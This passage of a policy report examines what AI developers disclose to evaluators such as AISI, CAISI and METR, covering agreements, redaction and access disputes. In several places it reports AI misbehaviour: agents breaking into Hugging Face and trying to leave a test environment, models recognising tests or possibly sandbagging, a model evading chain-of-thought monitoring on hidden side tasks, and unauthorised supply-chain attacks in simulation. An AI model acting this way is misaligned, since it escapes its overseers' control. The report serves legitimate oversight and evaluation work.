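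Google DeepMind's account uses broader language. Isaac and Larter list "sharing access to our proprietary models, data and ideas" as part of the partnership, along with technical discussions and joint publications. DSIT's text mentions neither proprietary data nor publication in its section on AISI. Isaac and Larter may be referring to a separate document, because the memorandum they describe focuses on safety research, while the published one covers much else. In either case, they say the sharing is meant to speed up research. The research topics they list, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, could eventually improve tests, but AISI would still need facts about each new model to interpret its test results.

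None of the three memoranda sets a deadline for sending information before a test, requires notice of later changes, or gives AISI a say in what counts as relevant. They also don't specify what happens if a developer sends nothing. However, all three allow separate binding agreements, and AISI may well have contracts with developers that cover confidentiality and access in detail. The gaps in the memoranda therefore suggest that the British government hasn't publicly committed developers to much, but they are only weak evidence that AISI receives little.

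### Loose or exact wording

NIST presents flexibility as a strength of the 2026 agreements because it lets the parties respond quickly to advances in AI. The first American agreements give this view some support. The American institute signed them in August 2024, two weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. A fixed list of information to share might have left out the raw chain of thought, which later became one of the most useful things for an evaluator to read.

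General terms are also quicker to negotiate, and a company can sign them without asking its lawyers to approve every item. When testing is voluntary, a long list could put off a developer that would otherwise have taken part, and a testing body with no access would learn much less than one with a vague agreement. Lawyers may also treat a list as a maximum, so an engineer who would have answered a tester's informal question might have to refuse because the answer isn't on the list.

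Loose wording in an agreement saves time mainly at the signing. The two sides still have to settle what the developer will share, and they may end up doing it a few days before a release, when the testers are busiest and the company is least willing to wait. The outcome can then depend on personal contacts between their staff. If a helpful engineer leaves the company or the testing body gets a new director, the testers may have to start again.

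Vague terms also make missing information harder to interpret. If an agreement names the system prompt and the developer doesn't send it, testers know that something is wrong and can report it. If the agreement mentions only "technical information", the developer may have withheld the prompt, forgotten it or never realised that anyone wanted it. A government that used different vague terms with each company would struggle to compare the companies.

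The best argument for loose wording is that precise wording could drive developers away, but that risk applies mostly to long or intrusive lists. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code, which names many of these items, so a short list would probably not drive them away. CGTN quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. A government could improve its information terms without settling that dispute.

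One workable compromise is a general agreement with a one-page annex. The annex would list the minimum information the developer must provide for every test, starting with items that take minutes to send, such as the model version, the system prompt and the state of each filter. Testers could ask for anything else, and the developer would either send it or give a written reason for refusing. Both sides could revise the annex every six months, without reopening the agreement, to cover new developments comparable to the chain of thought.

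## What evaluators have received in practice

The public wording of the agreements commits developers to little, so accounts of actual tests are better evidence of what developers share. These accounts probably make developers look more open than they are, because an evaluator that received almost nothing has little to publish, and one that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the developer. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information.

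### The joint test of o1

OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access to o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. The institutes published a joint report on 18 December. They ran separate tests of hacking, biology and software development, and compared o1 with earlier models. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best earlier model solved 35%.

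The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added a simple way for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and that more time could have broadened their findings.

OpenAI's score on the same challenges with its own scaffold would have helped the institutes tell whether the fault lay in the model or in their own software. A list of planned changes would have helped them tell whether OpenAI would fix it before release. Without them, the institutes could say that o1 was better than earlier models at these challenges, but not how good it might become with better tools.

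### Safeguard details shared in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a longer collaboration with CAISI and AISI, this time to find weaknesses in safeguards. CAISI tested the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user, and AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Both bodies tested Anthropic's safeguards. The table summarises the companies' own accounts.

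| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected | Helpful-only versions, and safeguards that testers could switch off one by one |
| Safeguards | Prototypes, before deployment | Prototypes, before deployment |
| Documents | Design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities, detailed content policies | Internal policy guidance |
| Data from the safeguards | Classifier scores | Chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse |
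| Changes that followed | Fixed individual flaws and redesigned part of the safeguards | Fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day; made software fixes, adjusted enforcement and retrained classifiers |

This is much more than the public memoranda promise, and it affected both the tests and the products. A tester who sees only a refusal learns that one attempt failed. If she also sees the classifier's score, she can tell whether the attempt nearly succeeded and decide whether to continue that line of testing. The monitor's chain of thought lets her check whether the monitor identified the request as harmful or blocked it for an irrelevant reason, in which case a slightly different request might get through. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* likewise reports that the testers' findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences.

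The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which successes to describe. Security flaws are also the easiest subject for developers to be open about, because they want to find the flaws before attackers do and can usually fix them without delaying a product. A developer has more to lose by sharing an internal result that suggests a model is too dangerous to release. The 2025 collaborations show that companies will share sensitive documents when they and the testers want the same thing. They are weaker evidence of what companies would do when the testers' findings might prevent a launch.

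### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month that it described its work with the two governments. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate the model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

That is shorter than the one to two weeks that AISI allows for its automated tests alone. Staff would have had to rush the quality checks, and they would have had little time to investigate anything odd by hand. Apollo did notice signs that the model recognised its tests. To find out how much this affected the low rates of deception, Apollo would have had to design new tests that the model was less likely to recognise, run them and read the transcripts.

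AISI continued to study Sonnet 4.5 after its release. In November 2025, it published alignment tests of Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models, one of which it had tested before Anthropic released it. Alignment tests look at whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than what it is able to do. The short period before release therefore limited what AISI could tell Anthropic while the launch could still be changed, but AISI was able to learn more about Sonnet 4.5 afterward.

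AISI's testing of new models' abilities differed greatly from its work on safeguards, even though Anthropic was the developer in both cases. AISI could study safeguards over several versions because Anthropic reuses much of their design from one model to the next. A new model's abilities are unknown until late in training, when the company is also preparing to sell the model.

### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

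METR's evaluations describe what the developer supplied in more detail than most government evaluations do. METR is a private non-profit and has no government powers or access to classified information, so its experience is only a rough guide to what CAISI or AISI receives.

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of whether GPT-5 might cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and operating beyond human control, or by sabotaging an AI developer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that all three were unlikely.

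That conclusion depended partly on what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI let METR read the model's chain of thought and attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. It also made attestations about the model's training, including whether OpenAI had directly trained the chain of thought. This mattered because METR was reading the chain of thought for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and such training could have hidden them.

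METR couldn't confirm OpenAI's attestations about GPT-5 by running the model. Its conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to be catastrophic therefore depended on the attestations being true and on OpenAI's own tests being good enough to have found a problem. A developer that has run few tests can also more easily attest that none of its internal results contradict METR's.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because METR had received confidential information. Readers can't tell whether this requirement changed anything, but the disclosure at least lets them allow for the possibility.

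By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI was sharing actual benchmark scores as well.

### The Hugging Face transcripts

METR and Redwood Research received more direct evidence in August 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did, in order, often with its reasoning.

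If OpenAI had supplied only an attestation that the agents broke in because of a configuration error and had no wider aims, the investigators could have repeated it or asked for a more precise one. With transcripts, they can check whether the error came before or after the agents' first attempt to leave the test environment. They can also look for things that nobody at OpenAI thought to mention, such as an agent that carried on or stopped after noticing it had reached a real company. If OpenAI's staff had labelled an action accidental, the investigators could read the steps that led to it and disagree.

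Transcripts can also help investigators estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If 1,300 transcripts were a random sample of an agent's work, a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 500 would have about a 93% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.998^1300). The five samples per evaluation that the EU's Code requires would have about a 1% chance of including it. But transcripts from a known incident are not a random sample, so they can't show how often OpenAI's agents behave this way in ordinary work. To estimate that, investigators would need transcripts from normal days, or at least the total number of runs.

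Evaluators also need time to read what they receive. At ten minutes each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 217 hours, and the researchers were at OpenAI's offices for six days. A small team could manage this only by dividing the work, sampling, or using AI models to find the passages that people should read. Even if a developer shared everything, its evaluators could still understand it poorly.

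The investigators couldn't query the model itself. If an agent's reasoning suggested that it believed it was in a simulation, for instance, they couldn't tell the same model that it wasn't and see whether it behaved differently.

### What METR received for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) prints METR's findings in METR's own words and lists the evidence behind them. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved users.

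METR wanted to know how far the model could automate AI research. It received:

- scores on 212 benchmarks, as part of what Anthropic told it about this model and earlier ones;
- answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it;
- an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that follows AI's contribution to research;
- 10 business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible;
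- another source, which METR said it could not disclose.

METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge about earlier models. It also used the API to run three tasks of its own. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models on one of them, a contest to train a small language model quickly. It remained below expert level on the two that required more judgement, an open-ended research project and a set of conceptual arguments. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model's weaknesses.

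From this, METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any public one but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is a much more specific finding than the attestations about GPT-5 could have supported. The 212 scores also leave less room for selective reporting than a handful would, although METR couldn't rule it out without knowing which tests Anthropic had omitted.

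The interview was useful because it covered evidence that an outside evaluator can't easily reproduce. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers mainly because its staff have used the model heavily and found that it doesn't come close. In CoBench, one of the company's internal tests, a model is given a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the causes of real faults. An evaluator can question the staff involved about both kinds of evidence and check whether their answers fit the scores.

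METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have trained its models specifically for tasks like the training contest, which would make the impressive result a poor guide to how they would perform on other research. Anthropic could have addressed this concern by briefly describing the training tasks. METR also relied on an undisclosed source to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so readers have to take part of that judgement on trust.

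METR had ten business days, half of what the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most tests. That was enough because METR asked a fairly narrow question and didn't try to check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the risk from automated research is low. That is accurate, but METR did less to test that view than someone skimming the summary might assume.

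### The September 2026 request about AISI

The same system card lists no tests by AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every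 new frontier model".

The policy could have applied to earlier models without excluding AISI if American agencies had finished in time for AISI to run its own tests before release. Earlier system cards include AISI's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has four sections on AISI's results, and the Opus 5 system card also includes some.

| Model | Date of system card | AISI tests that it includes |
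|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Hacking ability, strength of safeguards, alignment, and how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5 | Between June and September 2026 | Hacking ability, at least |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None listed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Alignment, at least |

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international safety work. The two newspaper stories appeared seventeen days apart, but AISI was excluded for longer than that, since Anthropic had finished testing Mythos 5.1 without it by 1 September.

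These events make it harder to judge how open a developer is. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the American government to expand access to more partners, including foreign ones. A reader who looked only at what AISI received would conclude that Anthropic had become more secretive over the summer, when the decision may have been largely the government's. A memorandum between Britain and an American company can therefore fail even when both want to keep to it. Google DeepMind's promise of "priority" access, for example, doesn't cover the case where a third party wants access first.

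### What AISI could not test

The gap mattered most for hacking. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cyber tasks overall than any model it had released before. It placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but said the model was getting closer to the upper one, where a model can carry out complete operations without human help.

AISI's "cyber ranges" are suited to testing that distinction. They are simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps by itself. Anthropic included AISI's range tests in the system card for Opus 5. The Mythos 5.1 card lists four tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic ran them all. All four involve finding or exploiting software flaws, which is only part of a complete operation. The card contains no outside result that supports the tier Anthropic chose for the model, though the tier may be correct.

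Earlier tests show how quickly a cyber range result can go out of date. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of the model. The checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If AISI had received only the first version, its published results would have understated what the newer one could do.

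AISI would have learned almost nothing about Fable 5.1's hacking ability by testing the model after its release, like any other customer. On most interfaces, when Anthropic's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's scores on hacking tests are therefore nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Without the safeguards, Fable 5.1 produced a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials in a test based on the Firefox browser.

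A tester who didn't know about the substitution would report a false negative. Reading the system card would prevent that mistake, because the tester would know the score belonged to a different model, but she would still need access to Mythos 5.1 to get the right score.

A second gap concerned monitoring of the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. The June card had a section on AISI's findings about monitoring, and a similar section in September would have provided a useful second opinion.

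Private firms tested some of the other areas. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that none was a serious breach, partly because the four that ended in a working exploit had all needed help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models to achieve similar results alone, but it gives no measurement to support this. Readers see METR's findings in its own words, but most of Trajectory Labs' findings through Anthropic's interpretation.

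### Access after the reversal

AISI kept publishing during the dispute. On 28 September, it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The publication date doesn't show when AISI received the model, so the report is poor evidence of whether OpenAI followed the White House's request.

The clearest sign of restored access is the system card for Mythos 5.2. The headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the card's alignment assessment includes a section on AISI's tests. They also show a report from METR. Anthropic released the model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If AISI received it only after the Telegraph's report, it had at most 20 working days before the launch, which would just meet the Code's figure,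 but it could equally have had three.

The reversal concerned access to models, and the reports about it don't mention documents. AISI could have regained that access and still know less than it did in 2025, when Anthropic sent it classifier scores and a list of known vulnerabilities. A single section on alignment is also narrower than the four areas covered in June, although AISI doesn't have to repeat every test on every upgrade, and developers don't have to publish every result.

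AISI has tested more than models. In July 2026, it described how its staff were attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. An evaluator can't do this with an ordinary API account. The company has to give access to an internal system or build a copy of it, and explain enough about how it works for the evaluator to interpret a failure.

### Training data, internals and documentation

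In January 2026, published accounts described poor access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators could often only send queries, and that they received limited information that was often impossible to verify. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. By these accounts, evaluators rarely got training data, a model's internals or even basic documentation. The later cases support this for training data and internals, but less clearly for documentation.

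Developers still disclose the least about training data. The Mythos 5.1 card describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which Anthropic cleaned and filtered. That passage doesn't name the topics Anthropic left out, although naming them is a minimal item in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the equivalent section for Mythos 5.2. METR might have received more in private, but its uncertainty about the training contest suggests it didn't receive enough to settle a fairly simple question.

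Outside evaluators have gained little access to model internals either. Anthropic analyses the inner workings of its models itself and publishes some of the results. The outside groups that tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 all did so by sending requests. METR could also read the model's reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues still count that as black-box access. The classifier scores that Anthropic shared in 2025 gave somewhat deeper access, but to the workings of a filter rather than the model itself.

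Documentation has improved for a few evaluators. METR received attestations in 2025, and a year later it received 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview. It also received non-public information from four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and internal data for its November estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic promises to give some outside reviewers the passages it removes from the public versions of its risk reports. January's finding is now out of date if it meant that nobody outside the companies gets basic documentation.

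It may still be accurate for most evaluators. METR is close to a best case, because it has worked with these companies for years and is unusually careful to list what it receives. The public record is less detailed for the government bodies. The most detailed case for both AISI and CAISI is still the 2025 safeguard collaboration, even though CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers may have given CAISI full documentation for all of those evaluations, or only access to the models.

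## When withholding is justified, and how sensitive material can be shared

Developers have some good reasons for withholding information. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. But a reason for withholding one item may not apply to the next, and many reasons justify only restricting who sees an item and how, not withholding it entirely. Testers can't assess a developer's reasons if the developer answers every request with "confidential".

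### Trade secrets

A rival would learn most from a developer's training methods, data mix, use of computing power and scaffold design. Evaluators could leak these by accident. Charnock and colleagues warn that a reviewer who works with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of questions in a test or how often the model refused, since neither would do much to help a rival build a better model.

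One way to share trade secrets is a reading room, where evaluators read documents at the developer's offices and leave without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators can still remember what they read, which is one reason to adopt the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues also propose for people who move between auditing and the industry. A reading room also slows the work, because an evaluator can't check a table against her own data unless the developer lets her bring the data in.

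### Theft of model weights

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. This risk is a strong reason not to give evaluators a copy of the model, but it doesn't apply to documents. It doesn't rule out most experiments either, since evaluators can run them through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues note that such interfaces can support some grey-box and white-box methods.

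An interface can still leak a little information about a model. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. A developer worried about this could limit the number of log-probability queries instead of refusing them all.

### Hazardous content and details that help attackers

A transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous is hazardous, and so is the helpful-only model that produced it. A developer can reasonably restrict both to people who have passed background checks or, in a government body, hold a security clearance. The scores and sample sizes from the same test are far less sensitive, and a redacted report can usually include them.

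Known vulnerabilities, ways past the filters and the filters' thresholds are the hardest items to decide about, because they are very useful to testers and would be just as useful to attackers. Time-limited accounts suit this material because they open only the files a tester needs, log which ones she opens and expire when the test ends. The case for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed a flaw, unless the same attack might work on other models.

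Developers are right to worry about evaluators' security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

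A testing body can meet this concern with its own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, an animal code name for each unreleased model, and a rule that only the people evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn that confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something can give information away.

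### Privacy, staff time and how a government might use the material

Records of real misuse can contain users' conversations, and internal messages can name employees. Privacy justifies protecting those conversations and names, but not withholding incident counts or transcripts of the developer's own tests, which normally involve no customers. The developer can remove names or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, use an AI model to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The developer may have written the instructions for the summary, so a tester who receives one should at least choose the questions it answers and check a few of the originals.

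Lack of staff time is a fair objection to a long series of interviews or a specially built interface, especially just before a release, but a weak objection to sending a system prompt or test report that already exists. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the protections also take staff time, and suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to manage communication with the evaluator.

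The last concern applies only to governments. A testing body might pass a document to other agencies or a foreign partner, or the government might use it against the company. American developers have reason to worry about this, given the number of agencies involved in CAISI's tests and the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The concern is strongest for incident reports and alarming internal results, and hardly applies to the version number or the state of the filters.

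An agreement could name everyone who may see sensitive material and limit its use to testing and safety. It should allow exceptions, because a testing body that found signs of an imminent attack would need to warn people.

Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries can likely solve the security and staffing problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (hackers hired to find flaws). This comparison works well for documents but less well for a helpful-only model, which could do more harm in the wrong hands than a set of accounts.

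### Keeping test questions from the developer

Testers have secrets too. Leaking a government's test questions would spoil the test and might reveal what the government knows about a weapon or an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

Several of the protections for developers make it easier for them to see what testers are investigating. Giving testers access through an interface protects the weights, but every question then passes through computers that the developer controls. A record of the files a tester opened also shows the developer what the tester suspects. The no-logging guarantee that AISI asks for is little burden to developers, but AISI would find it hard to verify. If AISI ran the model on its own computers, its questions would stay private, but the developer would have to trust it with the weights.

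A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into, could in principle protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, and the tester loads the questions. A program that both sides have inspected then runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on, such as a score.

Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They also think that such privacy tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended probing, because a tester who sees only a score can't read a strange answer and decide what to try next.

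Until enclaves improve, testers can use replaceable questions through the ordinary interface and save the most valuable ones for a setting they control. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from gaming but also to give companies a chance to correct factual errors. Testers could do both by using a few retired questions to explain their scoring method.

### How a redacted report works

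Reading rooms and enclaves give the public no information. For outsiders, the main option is a report from which the developer has removed sensitive passages, with a log of what it removed. Based on METR's recent practice and the proposals of Brundage and colleagues, the process could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on what the developer may remove and what the evaluator may say about the removals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.
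2. The evaluator studies the material and writes a complete private report. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote one for each of the four companies.
3. The developer marks what it wants removed and gives its reasons. In that exercise, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.
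4. The evaluator takes out the marked passages. For each one, she writes a general description in the log, such as "results of an internal test", and states whether it affected her conclusions.
5. The public gets the redacted version. The full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator.

With a good redaction log, readers can tell minor cuts from major ones. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted: details of the checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer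 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance.

The process takes a lot of work, and its main weakness is that the developer decides what to remove. An agreement could let a third party settle disputes, but that party would need to see the secrets too. A log also misses evidence that a developer leaves out of its report without marking the omission. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized their results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

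### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Few evaluators could commit that much staff time, about 28 person-weeks, to every new model. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

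On 15 October, while this work was going on, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six-member team has company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic could still have a right to redact, which would let it remove the evidence behind a conclusion even though it couldn't stop METR from publishing that conclusion.

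METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The table compares METR's evidence with what it could publish. The table draws partly on Bot Mutiny's summary and on Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

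| Question | What METR could use | What readers received |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Benchmark scores of internal models, and data on training and computing power | An estimate from benchmark scores of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Anthropic's own analyses, and interviews with staff | METR's guess of about 80%, which it called substantially uncertain |
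| Will anything slow progress down? | An analysis of possible bottlenecks | The conclusion that METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, without the analysis |
| Had Anthropic's models of 15 July crossed its early warning threshold? | A private version of the company's August risk report, and other internal data | The public version, and METR's view that they plausibly had |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, answers the last question. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

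METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had said that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

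The explanation is plausible for details of training. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for achieving it could increase the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose led to a particular redaction. The explanation is also about publication, and is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a testing body, which doesn't build competing models, as long as that body can keep it secret. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

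One statement in the August risk report is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether the factor was above or below two would hardly help rivals build a better model, so the company could have published that uncertainty with little harm to itself.

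Readers can't retest the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, but they can compare its main conclusion with the record of public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest little change in pace, apart from one jump. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations shaped the result.

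For the rest, readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a noticeably different figure. The redacted evidence also may not all have pointed to faster progress.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could simply verify.

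The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect. A reader can accept a short verdict on a company's accounts because the accounting rules are public and mostly settled. In AI, experts still disagree about what the evidence means, so they need to see it before they can challenge a verdict. A testing body with full access would help with the government's own decisions, but if it published only its conclusions, outside experts could not challenge them.

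### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff, and company rules determine what staff can say. These rules were publicly disputed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information and mishandled such information "outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The first reports said the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information. On 9 October, the company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns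 or speaking out".

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, summarised in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details.

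Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

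EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the dismissals as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been assigned to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule over a harmless breach. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke.

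Whoever is right, evaluators may now hear less. After three colleagues have lost their jobs, an employee who isn't sure what she may say has good reason to stay quiet, and the evaluator won't know what she left out. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person to save time, but that could make the problem worse if every answer had to go through that person.

A testing agreement could list the subjects that staff may discuss freely with testers and name someone who must decide doubtful cases in writing within a day or two. It could also protect employees who follow this procedure. An engineer could then explain to a tester why a filter had failed without fearing for her job, though the company could still dismiss someone who gave training secrets to a rival.

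## Judging an agreement whose terms and results are secret

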